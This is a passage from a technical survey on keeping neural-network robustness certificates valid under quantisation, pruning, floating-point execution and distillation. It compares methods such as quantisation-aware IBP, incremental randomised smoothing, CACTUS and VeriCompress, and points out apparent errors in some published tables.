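Suppose the margin for an image is a sum of 100 inputs between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight, and quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest 0.01. Each weight moves by up to 0.005, so the margin can move by up to 0.5. Most of the rounding errors usually cancel, so the typical shift is 0.03 or less and accuracy barely changes. But a proof that the original margin stays above 0.3 doesn't guarantee that the quantised margin stays positive, because rounding could lower it by as much as 0.5. Lechner, Žikelić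 and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, cite an earlier demonstration that networks verified as robust can become vulnerable after quantisation.

### *HYDRA*'s test at 12, 8 and 6 bits

Sehwag and colleagues quantised their adversarially trained VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, both at full size and with 99% of its weights removed. They thought PGD was unsuitable for attacking the quantised networks because rounding makes the output change in steps, which leaves no useful gradient. Instead they used adversarial examples made for the 32-bit network ("transferred") and Square Attack, a random search that is also part of AutoAttack.

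| Network | Bits | Clean accuracy | Transferred attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 12 | 82.7% | 60.8% | 64.1% |
| | 8 | 82.5% | 62.1% | 71.7% |
| | 6 | 81.2% | 61.0% | 75.4% |
| 99% pruned | 12 | 73.1% | 49.4% | 52.4% |
| | 8 | 72.7% | 51.0% | 61.2% |
| | 6 | 72.5% | 50.6% | 65.4% |

Going from 12 bits to 8 lowered the pruned network's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. The transferred attack rules out the large gains in robustness that both networks seem to make under Square Attack as they lose bits. It shows that the unpruned 6-bit network's robust accuracy is at most 61.0%, so Square Attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 14.4% of the test images, compared with at least 3.3% at 12 bits. Square Attack probably misses more at 6 bits because it tries random changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, and coarse rounding hides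 many of the small improvements that guide this search.

The transferred attack is probably weak too. A 12-bit network should behave almost exactly like the 32-bit one, yet its accuracy was 60.8% under the transferred attack, while the 32-bit network's was 51.9% under PGD and 48.3% under AutoAttack. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) also found that an attack computed on a full-precision network did slightly less damage to its 8-bit copy, and warned that an attack designed for the quantised network could be stronger. One way to build such an attack is to ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did against similar defences. *HYDRA*'s test did not include one, so it shows that 8 bits preserve clean accuracy but leaves open whether they preserve robustness.

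### Proofs about the arithmetic a device uses

Even an unquantised network rounds. Most proofs assume exact real numbers, while devices use floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, took a formally verified certifier that assumes exact arithmetic and searched for certificates that fail when the network actually runs. The failures had tiny radii that grew as precision fell:

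| Format | l2 radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | $10^{-16}$ to $5 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 32-bit | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 16-bit | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$ |

Murray's search found no false certificates for test images on normally trained 32-bit networks at the radii people usually certify. However, an attacker who controls the weights can create them. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network kept 98.3% clean accuracy and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, at least 370 were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

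Murray corrects this by requiring a larger margin. The usual Lipschitz check requires the margin to exceed $K\epsilon$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant and $\epsilon$ the radius. The corrected check adds to $K\epsilon$ an upper bound on how much rounding can change the result anywhere within that radius. This reduced certified accuracy only slightly on every dataset tested except CIFAR-10, where measurements taken before deployment recovered most of the loss.

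Floating-point results also depend on the order of additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, but $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that use such differences to switch on hidden behaviour only on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this behaviour. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless it overflows. An integer network can therefore be better suited to proof than a floating-point one, provided the verifier models the integer arithmetic.

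### Interval bounds for integers

Lechner and colleagues extended IBP to do this. A quantised ReLU neuron multiplies whole-number inputs by whole-number weights, rescales the sum, rounds it down and clips it to the available range:

$$y = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\Big\lfloor M\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j + b\Big)\Big\rfloor,\; 0,\; 2^N - 1\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the rescaling factor and $N$ is the number of bits in the output. Rounding and clipping never lower the output when the sum rises, so IBP can apply them to both ends of the sum's range.

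Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −2, no bias, $M = 1/4$ and a 3-bit output. If its first input lies between 10 and 14 and its second between 5 and 7, the weighted sum lies between 16 and 32. Multiplying by $M$ and rounding down gives a range of 4 to 8, which the 3-bit limit reduces to 4 to 7. Rounding can also remove uncertainty. If the sum lay between 16 and 19, the output would always be 4.

Training uses these integer bounds in the forward pass and ignores the rounding in the backward pass, much as *HYDRA* does for its masks. The loss penalises any wrong class whose upper bound reaches the correct class's lower bound.

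Lechner and colleagues also built a complete verifier. It first computes integer bounds for the whole region around an image. If these don't prove robustness, it uses PGD to search the region for an adversarial example. If PGD finds none, the verifier splits the region in two and repeats the process on each half. The splitting must eventually end because a quantised network accepts only finitely many inputs. In practice it can take far too long, since a budget of four steps allows up to nine values for each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels. The experiments had a limit of 20 seconds per image.

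The table compares 8-bit networks trained this way with the best earlier results for quantised networks. The last two columns give certified accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | Budget of 1 step | Budget of 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Earlier verifier | 97.1% | 99% (subset of images) | 53% |
| | Quantisation-aware IBP | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Earlier verifier | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
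| | Quantisation-aware IBP | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from training. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with the larger perturbation budget, splitting reduced the share of undecided images only from 19.2% to 18.5%. The budgets are also small. If a step is one level of an 8-bit image, four steps are about 0.016 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, while full-precision MNIST networks are usually tested at 0.3.

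The method did badly on CIFAR-10. With strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), clean accuracy was 30.0% and certified accuracy at four steps (4/255) was 22.4%. With weak weight decay, clean accuracy rose to 83.1% but certified accuracy fell to zero. Full-precision IBP certifies about 35% of images at 8/255, twice the perturbation budget.

Lechner and colleagues trace the problem to clipping. In the example, the upper end of the range was 8 before the limit cut it to 7. A small change in the weights might move it to 7.9 before rounding, but the clipped value would still be 7, so training gets no signal to narrow the range. Ordinary ReLU neurons avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. A quantised neuron's actual values may stay well below the limit even when its bounds reach it, so a number format chosen to suit the values can be too narrow for the bounds. Lechner and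 colleagues suggest letting the format adapt to both.

### Limiting the difference between two networks

As with pruning, a proof for the full-precision network can carry over to the quantised one if the proved margin is more than twice the largest change in any class score. If the proved margin is 0.5 and no score changes by more than 0.2, the quantised network's margin is at least 0.1.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) computes such limits using zonotopes, which represent each neuron's value as a linear function of shared uncertain quantities and so keep some of the correlations that IBP loses. A quantised neuron's output rises in steps between two flat sections, and the method encloses this shape between two parallel lines. For an input between −4 and 6, relaxing the rounding and the ReLU separately leaves a vertical gap of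 3.25 between the lines. Relaxing them together reduces the gap to 2.84 and adds one uncertain quantity instead of two.

The tests used ACAS Xu, a standard set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. For the two smallest input regions, the more precise version of the method gave limits 70–85% narrower than an earlier symbolic method and took 65–80% less time, but the earlier method gave tighter limits for larger regions. A simpler version was nearly 300 times faster than the earlier method on average, with looser but still useful limits. These networks are much smaller than the image classifiers in *HYDRA*, and the limits tend to loosen with depth, so it isn't clear that they would be tight enough to transfer a certificate for a VGG-16.

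Training can also prepare a network for rounding. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a rounding step, so Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, train against the worst weight changes of a chosen size.

### Smoothing on integer hardware

Randomised smoothing works with any base network, so certifying a quantised one requires only a new count of its votes. The noise is harder to handle, because drawing it from a Gaussian and adding it to an image takes floating-point arithmetic, which some low-power chips lack. Lin and colleagues considered storing rounded Gaussian noise in advance, but rejected this because they thought the rounding error would undermine the proof.

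The guarantee from randomised smoothing seems to survive when the Gaussian noise is rounded to whole numbers. If an image's pixel values are already whole numbers, adding Gaussian noise and then rounding gives the same result as adding rounded noise. We can therefore treat the rounding as the first step of the base network, and the original theorem applies with its usual radius.

Their own solution is a discrete Gaussian, which produces only whole numbers. The probability of drawing $h$ is proportional to $e^{-h^2/2\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma$ equal to one step, the noise is 0 with probability 40%, 1 or −1 with probability 24% each, and 2 or −2 with probability 5% each. The radius has the same form as before, with the discrete distribution in place of $\Phi$. A device can look up the inverse in a stored table and report the squared radius to avoid taking a square root. The proof assumes that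 noise on a grid has the same shape in every direction, which is only approximately true. The error should be small when the noise spreads over many steps, as it does at $\sigma = 0.25$, which is about 64 steps.

Lin and colleagues trained 8-bit networks with this noise on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories. Certified accuracy was close to that of full-precision smoothing, with small losses in a few cases. It was higher than when they added continuous noise and then quantised the image, especially at large $\sigma$. However, they calculate certified accuracy only over images on which the classifier did not abstain. If it abstained on 400 of 1,000 images and certified 480 of the others correctly at some radius, they would report 80%, while the usual definition gives 48%. Their figures are therefore not comparable with *HYDRA*'s.

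The gain in speed is clearer. On a desktop processor, quantisation cut the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies from 194.4 seconds to 55.8 (3.5 times faster), and the time for a Caltech-101 image from 159.9 seconds to 29.5 (5.4 times faster). On an iPhone 11, the full-precision version needed more than eight minutes for one CIFAR-10 image.

### Adjusting an old smoothing certificate

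Certifying every compressed version of a network from scratch is slow. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reuses the votes from the original network. Ugare and colleagues run the compressed network on the same noisy copies and count how often its answer differs from the original's stored one. They then use this count to compute an upper limit $\zeta$ on the probability that the two networks disagree.

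Let $f$ be the original network, $f'$ the compressed one and A the certified class. Whenever $f'$ fails to answer A, either $f$ also failed to answer A or the two networks disagreed. The probability of the first event cannot exceed the sum of the other two:

$$\mathbb{P}(f' \neq A) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(f \neq A) + \mathbb{P}(f' \neq f) \;\le\; (1 - p_A) + \zeta$$

So $f'$ answers A with probability at least $p_A - \zeta$. If this is above one half, the smoothing theorem gives the compressed network a certified radius of

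$$R' = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A - \zeta)$$

Both $p_A$ and $\zeta$ are statistical estimates, and their chances of error add up. With 0.1% for each, the new certificate has at most a 0.2% chance of being wrong. The next table shows the effect of $\zeta = 0.01$ at $\sigma = 0.25$:

| Lower bound on $p_A$ | Original radius | Adjusted radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.210 | 0.202 |
| 0.90 | 0.320 | 0.307 |
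| 0.98 | 0.513 | 0.470 |
| 0.9993 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The adjustment shrinks the certified radius slightly in the first two rows but a lot in the last, because $\Phi^{-1}$ is very steep near 1. Ugare and colleagues therefore certify the compressed network directly, without using the old certificate, when $p_A$ is above 0.99 for CIFAR-10 or 0.995 for ImageNet.

For other images, the method saves samples because a probability near zero can be estimated more precisely than one near 0.5 with the same number of samples. Suppose both networks classify 80% of noisy copies as A, $\sigma = 1$, and we run the compressed network 1,000 times. Without the original network's results, 800 votes out of 1,000 give a lower bound of about 0.76 on the probability of A and a radius of 0.7. If the original's bound comes from 100,000 samples, it is about 0.796. If the networks never disagree in the 1,000 runs, $\zeta$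 is about 0.007, and subtracting it from the original's bound gives 0.789 and a radius of 0.8.

This method works well on quantised networks. Converting the weights to 8-bit integers changed the smoothed classifiers' accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and average $\zeta$ was at most 0.01 for every network. The table gives the average speed-up in reaching the same average certified radius, with average $\zeta$ in brackets. Pruning here means magnitude pruning.

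| Network and dataset | $\sigma$ | 8-bit | 5% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.29× (0.006) | 1.35× (0.009) | 1.04× (0.04) |
| | 1.0 | 2.6× (0.009) | 2.7× (0.007) | 1.63× (0.02) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.19× (0.006) | 1.19× (0.01) | 0.87× (0.09) |
| | 1.0 | 1.43× (0.006) | 1.36× (0.01) | 0.87× (0.08) |

The speed-up is usually larger at high noise, where fewer images have $p_A$ close to 1. The largest speed-up in the main results was for the 8-bit ResNet-110 at $\sigma = 1$, where certifying 500 images took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, making it 4.1 times faster. These times exclude certifying the original network, so the method saves time only if that work is already done or several compressed versions share it. With enough samples, certifying the compressed network from scratch is better, because the adjusted radius cannot exceed the original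 one. In a test on CIFAR-10, this happened once the compressed network used about three-quarters as many samples as the original.

The method would be of little use for *HYDRA*'s most heavily pruned networks, which need new certificates. If $\zeta$ were 0.05, the adjusted radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ could not exceed 0.41, even for an image that the original network never misclassified. That is already below *HYDRA*'s threshold of 0.43, and a network that has lost 99% of its weights and then been fine-tuned probably disagrees with the original more often than $\zeta = 0.05$ allows.

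### Compilers and mixed precision

Compiling a network for a particular chip also changes its arithmetic, sometimes enough to change an answer. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens near a given input. Its test randomly changes the input, compares the compiled and original networks, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. With a limit of 0.1% on the probability of disagreement, the test accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and was inconclusive on 19.

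The test covers random changes, not the worst one, so an acceptance doesn't certify robustness. The experiments also drew changes uniformly from a small region, while smoothing needs Gaussian noise. But the method works with any distribution that can be sampled independently, so a version with Gaussian noise could provide $\zeta$ for the adjusted radius. At $\zeta = 0.001$, the radius of 0.513 in the earlier table would fall only to 0.508.

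Layers also differ in how much precision they need. With 20 layers, and four possible bit-widths for each layer's weights and four for its outputs, there are $4^{40}$ combinations, or about $10^{24}$. *ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) searches them with reinforcement learning. It proposes bit-widths for every layer, reduces them if the network exceeds its compute limit, fine-tunes the network briefly with noise, and uses incremental smoothing to estimate its average certified radius. The reward increases with this radius.

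Yang and colleagues report better clean accuracy and certified robustness than earlier mixed-precision methods on four networks, including a small vision transformer and an ImageNet ResNet-50. In many cases the quantised network matched the full-precision one with 1.5% of the operations. But rewarding average certified radius may favour easy images over hard ones, as Sun and colleagues found when it was used in training. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius would be a safer target for a device with a known perturbation budget.

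## Can compression be built into certified training?

Certified training can include compression, and the resulting networks seem to keep most of their certified accuracy with up to about 70% of their weights pruned. The usual approach is to train, compress and fine-tune a network separately for each size a device might need. CACTUS, which Xu and Singh proposed in 2025, trains a single network that should stay certifiable at several sizes without retraining. However, the published tables contain errors, and one of the most striking comparisons is hard to believe.

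### Training the full network and a pruned copy together

Ideally, training would find weights $\theta$ that work well at every compression level $s$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\min_{\psi \in \Psi_s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'} L\big(f_{\theta,\psi}(x'), y\big)\Big]\Big]$$

Here $\psi$ is one way of compressing the network to level $s$, such as a pruning mask, and $\Psi_s$ is the set of all such ways. The compressed network is $f_{\theta,\psi}$, and $x'$ ranges over the images within the perturbation budget. Computing the inner minimum means finding the best mask at each level, which would take far too long to do for every batch.

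CACTUS replaces this search with a small set $\mathcal{C}$ of compressed networks and minimises their average loss:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{f' \in \mathcal{C}} \Big[\lambda\, L_{\text{ordinary}}(f') + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{SABR}}(f')\Big]$$

The second loss comes from SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an attacked image. For pruning, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the full network and one copy with the smallest weights across the whole network removed. The percentage of weights removed is chosen at random between 25% and 75% for each batch.

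Suppose a network has four weights, 0.5, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.05, and the pruned copy keeps the two largest. The copy's loss adjusts only those two, while the full network's loss adjusts all four. CACTUS averages the two losses and then computes a new mask, since the ranking of the weights may have changed. The largest weights are therefore trained directly to classify images without the others. Adding more pruned copies to each batch made little difference.

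### Weight perturbation as a substitute for rounding

Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantisation CACTUS trains against the worst small change to the weights:

$$\Delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\; \Big[L_{\text{ordinary}}(f_{\theta+\Delta}) + L_{\text{SABR}}(f_{\theta+\Delta})\Big]$$

Rounding to the nearest multiple of a step $q$ moves each weight by at most $q/2$. If $\eta$ is at least $q/2$, the rounded network is one of the candidates in this search, so its loss cannot exceed the loss at $\Delta^*$. With a step of 0.02, for example, 0.137 becomes 0.14 and −0.051 becomes −0.06, and both changes are within $\eta = 0.01$.

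This argument needs the exact maximum, but CACTUS only approximates it by following gradients. The search is in effect an attack on the weights and, like PGD on images, can miss the worst case. If it finds a loss of 0.9 and the rounded network's loss is 1.2, training may lower the 0.9 without improving the rounded network. A true upper limit on the loss would avoid this. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Daniel, Lin and colleagues, 2020) computes a provably safe range for weight changes and connects it to quantisation.

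Even the exact maximum would bound only a training loss, so the rounded network must still be certified separately. The argument also doesn't cover the rounding of neuron outputs, which integer hardware requires.

Xu and Singh chose $\eta = 0.25$, which seems far too large for this purpose. *VeriCompress* (Kaur, Xiao and Salekin, 2024) plots the weights of a certifiably trained seven-layer network with the same layer sizes, and most lie within 0.2 of zero. An 8-bit grid over that range has a step of about 0.0016, so $\eta = 0.0008$, half a step, would be enough. If CACTUS's weights are similar, a change of 0.25 could set nearly all of them to zero, and no training could make a network accurate under that change. Yet the trained network has 51.3% clean accuracy at 8/255. Either the gradient search falls far short of the worst case, or the weights or $\eta$ are on a different scale from the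 one these figures suggest.

The choice still had a clear effect. The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| $\eta$ | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.5% / 36.3% | 45.2% / 28.5% | 42.4% / 16.7% |
| 0.25 | 51.3% / 32.7% | 48.2% / 31.9% | 49.4% / 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 50.9% / 28.5% | 48.2% / 28.1% | 46.3% / 27.9% |
| 1 | 21.3% / 15.4% | 20.5% / 16.7% | 19.7% / 15.9% |

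A larger $\eta$ reduces the loss from quantisation but gives a worse network to start with.

### Results at 70% pruning

Xu and Singh compared CACTUS with ordinary SABR training on a seven-layer convolutional network, using a complete verifier. They tested two pruning rules that CACTUS had not used in training. Local unstructured pruning removes the smallest weights in each layer, and global structured pruning removes the weakest channels across the whole network. The table again gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

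| Budget | Pruning | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | None | 79.2% / 62.8% | 78.3% / 61.9% |
| | 70%, local unstructured | 73.3% / 57.3% | 79.3% / 64.7% |
| | 70%, global structured | 71.6% / 54.9% | 76.4% / 61.6% |
| 8/255 | None | 52.4% / 35.1% | 52.0% / 34.8% |
| | 70%, local unstructured | 50.0% / 31.7% | 51.9% / 32.5% |
| | 70%, global structured | 46.2% / 22.4% | 50.8% / 30.4% |

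CACTUS's certified accuracy is less than one percentage point below SABR's before pruning and higher than SABR's after it. Its advantage is largest for structured pruning at 8/255, where it certifies 30.41% of images, compared with 22.38% for SABR.

With local unstructured pruning at 8/255, the figures are 32.46% and 31.73%. Random variation could easily explain this 0.73-point improvement, although Xu and Singh say that it does not explain their improvements. Over three runs, the standard deviations were 1.08 and 1.24 points, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.95 points, which is larger than the improvement itself.

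At 2/255, CACTUS's certified accuracy rises as local pruning removes more weights, from 61.9% to 63.2% at 50% pruning and 64.7% at 70%. Pruning can tighten the bounds, but tighter bounds don't explain why clean accuracy also rises by a percentage point. The result at 70% is slightly above the best that Kaulen and colleagues found by extensively tuning unpruned networks, so it needs repeating.

The comparison with HYDRA is less informative. Xu and Singh applied HYDRA to SABR-trained networks and report 26.3% certified accuracy at 8/255 with 70% of the weights removed. But they report only 29.1% for HYDRA with no pruning, 6 points below the SABR result, so something other than pruning had already lowered certified accuracy, perhaps poor fine-tuning settings. At 2/255, HYDRA reached 61.3% with 70% pruning, close to CACTUS with structured pruning.

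### Why would 16-bit rounding destroy a certificate?

The quantisation results appear to favour CACTUS much more strongly. QA-IBP here is Xu and Singh's reimplementation of the quantisation-aware form of IBP that Lechner and colleagues introduced.

| Budget | Format | QA-IBP | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 32-bit | 71.3% / 58.3% | 79.2% / 62.8% | 75.8% / 60.7% |
| | fp16 | | 67.2% / 31.3% | 74.7% / 58.3% |
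| | 8-bit | 64.5% / 56.9% | 68.3% / 17.9% | 71.2% / 58.3% |
| 8/255 | 32-bit | 36.8% / 22.5% | 52.4% / 35.1% | 51.3% / 32.7% |
| | fp16 | | 45.4% / 12.1% | 48.2% / 31.9% |
| | 8-bit | 32.6% / 20.8% | 42.2% / 1.1% | 49.4% / 28.8% |

SABR's certified accuracy at 8/255 falls from 35.13% to 12.11% in fp16 (16-bit floating point) and to 1.12% with 8-bit integers. Rounding is very unlikely to explain the fp16 drop. Except for extremely small weights, fp16 rounding changes a weight by at most one part in 2,048. For a neuron in the first layer, this has the same effect as changing each pixel value by at most 1/2,048, and the attacker can already change each value by 8/255, about 64 times as much.

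The pruning experiment also contradicts it. Zeroing half the weights in every layer changes the network far more than fp16 rounding does, yet it lowered SABR's certified accuracy at 8/255 by only 0.6 points.

SABR's clean accuracy also fell, by 7 points at 8/255 and 12 points at 2/255. Clean accuracy is measured without a verifier, so a problem with the verifier could explain the lost certificates but not this drop. At 2/255, clean accuracy was slightly higher with 8-bit integers than in fp16, although 8-bit rounding is much coarser. In *HYDRA*'s test, going from 12 bits to 8 lowered the unpruned network's clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

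A fault in the conversion seems more likely. The conversion may have mishandled batch normalisation's stored statistics, which would lower both accuracies. Or it may have used 16 bits for the additions as well as for storing the weights. In one layer, each neuron adds up 32,768 products. Once a running total in fp16 reaches 4, adding 0.001 no longer changes it, so many small contributions can disappear. CACTUS might withstand either fault because it trains the network against large changes to the weights.

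The paper's quantisation formula doesn't settle the matter, because it expresses an offset in rounding steps but subtracts it as if it were in the same units as the weights. Taken literally, the formula would give all weights between −0.2 and 0.2 the same value, which would make the network useless.

Anyone with the right hardware could check the fp16 result using the 145 downloadable trained networks in kkaulen's *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, which include seven-layer SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Rounding the weights of these SABR networks to fp16, converting them back to 32 bits and running the same verifier would isolate the effect of rounding. If certified accuracy hardly changed, the collapse must have another cause.

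QA-IBP is a more credible baseline for now. With 8-bit integers, CACTUS's certified accuracy is 1.4 percentage points higher than QA-IBP's at 2/255 and 8.1 points higher at 8/255. But the QA-IBP network at 8/255 was already weak before quantisation, with 22.5% certified accuracy, whereas well-tuned IBP reaches about 35%.

Xu and Singh also trained a network for both kinds of compression at once. At 8/255 it certified 31.2% of images after 70% pruning and 27.5% after 8-bit quantisation. They don't report a network that is both pruned and quantised, which a small device would probably need.

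### What happens at 99% pruning?

CACTUS's certified accuracy falls as more weights are pruned. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, it was 35.2% with 90% of the weights removed, 29.6% with 95% removed and 18.45% with 99% removed. In *HYDRA*, a CROWN-IBP network still had a certified accuracy of 39.4% with 99% of its weights removed.

CACTUS had the advantage of a larger network and a stronger verifier. Its network has 17.2 million weights, so about 172,000 remain at 99% pruning, compared with about 25,000 for *HYDRA*'s CNN-large. Xu and Singh used a complete verifier for this type of network, while Sehwag and colleagues used plain IBP, which usually certifies fewer images.

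Fine-tuning is the most likely reason for the difference. *HYDRA* learned a mask for the 99% ratio and then trained the remaining weights. CACTUS trained on copies of the network with at most 75% of their weights removed, and is meant to work without retraining. Robust fine-tuning had also restored most of the certified accuracy of Sehwag and colleagues' heavily pruned MixTrain network.

Batch normalisation may make pruning without fine-tuning even more harmful. Suppose a neuron's input typically varies by about 1, and pruning reduces this to 0.1. The batch normalisation layer still divides by the old value of 1, so the signal is ten times too weak until further training updates the statistics. *HYDRA*'s CROWN-IBP networks had no batch normalisation.

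However, the high-sparsity figures may not be reliable. CACTUS's reported lead over SABR in certified accuracy is exactly 2.78 points at all three ratios for 2/255, and again at 99% for 8/255. Four identical gaps are very unlikely in separate measurements. The figures for SABR at 90% pruning and 8/255 (32.45% clean and 18.67% certified) also appear as the results of an unpruned ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet.

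The CACTUS results also include a pruned MNIST network with 94.85% clean accuracy and 95.73% certified accuracy, which is impossible because certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. In another table, SABR's results appear one column too far to the left, which understates its certified accuracy at 70% pruning by almost 3 points. These look like mistakes in preparing the tables. They don't show that CACTUS fails, but its smaller advantages need an independent test.

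### Growing a small certified network from scratch

VeriCompress aims for one size from the start and never trains a full network first. It takes a large network with random weights, called the backbone, and a limit on the number of weights. It then works as follows:

1. Activate a random part of the backbone that fits the limit, and set all other weights to zero.
2. Train with the CROWN-IBP loss, updating the inactive weights as well as the active ones, so that new filters and neurons can become active.
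3. After a set number of epochs, rank the filters and neurons in each layer by the l2 norm of their weights, and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero until the network fits the limit again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends, then delete the inactive parts.

The result is an ordinary dense network with smaller layers. Large layers lose a bigger share of their weights than small ones, whereas *HYDRA* prunes the same share from every layer.

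Kaur and colleagues compared VeriCompress with structured pruning by HYDRA and by FaShapley, a 2023 method that scores each weight by the size of the weight times its gradient. All results are for a budget of 2/255 and list clean accuracy first, then certified accuracy under IBP.

| Dataset and backbone | Full network | Weights left | HYDRA | FaShapley | VeriCompress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 54.3% / 42.9% | 106,000 | 44.2% / 32.5% | 46.7% / 36.9% | 52.1% / 42.2% |
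| | | 85,000 | 32.5% / 22.0% | 32.1% / 26.8% | 50.6% / 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 66.3% / 47.0% | 3.3 million | 52.1% / 39.8% | 55.5% / 43.9% | 59.1% / 44.9% |
| | | 1.6 million | 10.0% / 10.0% | 19.5% / 14.2% | 55.1% / 43.8% |
| SVHN, 4 layers | 60.0% / 41.4% | 106,000 | 47.8% / 33.9% | 49.5% / 37.2% | 57.8% / 38.8% |
| | | 65,000 | 19.6% / 19.6% | 41.9% / 32.3% | 54.9% / 37.5% |
| SVHN, 7 layers | 73.8% / 55.4% | 3.3 million | 49.2% / 34.9% | 60.1% / 43.6% | 68.7% / 49.4% |
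| | | 2.2 million | 15.9% / 15.9% | 39.0% / 32.0% | 66.9% / 47.7% |

VeriCompress did better in every row. Kaur and colleagues put its average lead over the best alternative at 15.1 points of clean accuracy and 9.8 of certified accuracy. Much of that lead comes from the smaller size in each pair, where three of HYDRA's four networks gave the same answer for every input. At the larger sizes, the average leads are 6.5 and 3.4 points. Kaur and colleagues took the baseline figures from the FaShapley paper because they could not reproduce its results with the released code. Differences in training may therefore also contribute to the lead.

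VeriCompress certifies 43.8% of CIFAR-10 images with about a tenth of the seven-layer network's weights, compared with 35.2% for CACTUS at 90% pruning. Both started from architectures of the same size, and VeriCompress used the weaker verifier. If the CACTUS figure is right, training for one known size works better at this compression ratio than training one network for many sizes.

However, starting from a large backbone may not be worthwhile. The full four-layer network has 215,000 weights and certifies 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images. The compressed seven-layer network has more than seven times as many weights and certifies 0.9 points more, which is within its reported error of 1.2 points. In *HYDRA*, too, a pruned small network certified more images than a large one pruned to a similar size.

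### Can a student inherit a certificate?

Distillation trains a separate student network, so it needs no mask. Vaishnavi, Krish and colleagues (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Compressing Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary distillation is enough to compress a certifiably robust network, and how to improve the transfer. They describe their work as the first study of how compression interacts with certified robustness, although *HYDRA* had pruned certified networks two years earlier.

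Three of the same researchers developed a transfer method for randomised smoothing. In Certified Robustness Transfer, from Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, the student sees the same noisy images as the teacher and minimises

$$\big\|F_{\text{teacher}}(x+\varepsilon) - F_{\text{student}}(x+\varepsilon)\big\|_2$$

where $F$ gives the class probabilities. The loss contains no labels. If the teacher gives the correct class an average probability of 0.95 under noise and the student's average is 0.03 lower, the student's average is 0.92. A student that matches the teacher closely should therefore win most of the same votes. The student still gets its own certificate by sampling.

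A student can certify more images than its teacher. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$, a ResNet-110 teacher certified 57.4% of images at a radius of 0.5, while a student with a newer architecture, RegNetX, certified 59.4%. The same RegNetX architecture reached 56.4% when trained directly by the teacher's method.

These experiments give an idea of how much a small student could gain. They don't show how well it can imitate a large teacher, because they aimed to save training time and several used a student larger than its teacher. The table shows average certified radii for small and large networks trained directly, and for a large student taught by the small network. The ImageNet results use 500 images and $\sigma = 0.5$.

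| Dataset and networks | Training method | Small, direct | Large, taught by small | Large, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 | SmoothAdv | 0.531 | 0.519 | 0.547 |
| | SmoothMix | 0.522 | 0.540 | 0.550 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| | SmoothMix | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 |

SmoothAdv is Salman and colleagues' attack-based training method. On CIFAR-10, the small network is already within 0.03 of the large one, so a small student has little to gain by matching a large teacher. The gap on ImageNet is about 0.14, so ImageNet is a better test of distillation as compression. The larger ImageNet students gained almost nothing over their teachers, so this transfer appears to depend more on the teacher than on the student's capacity.

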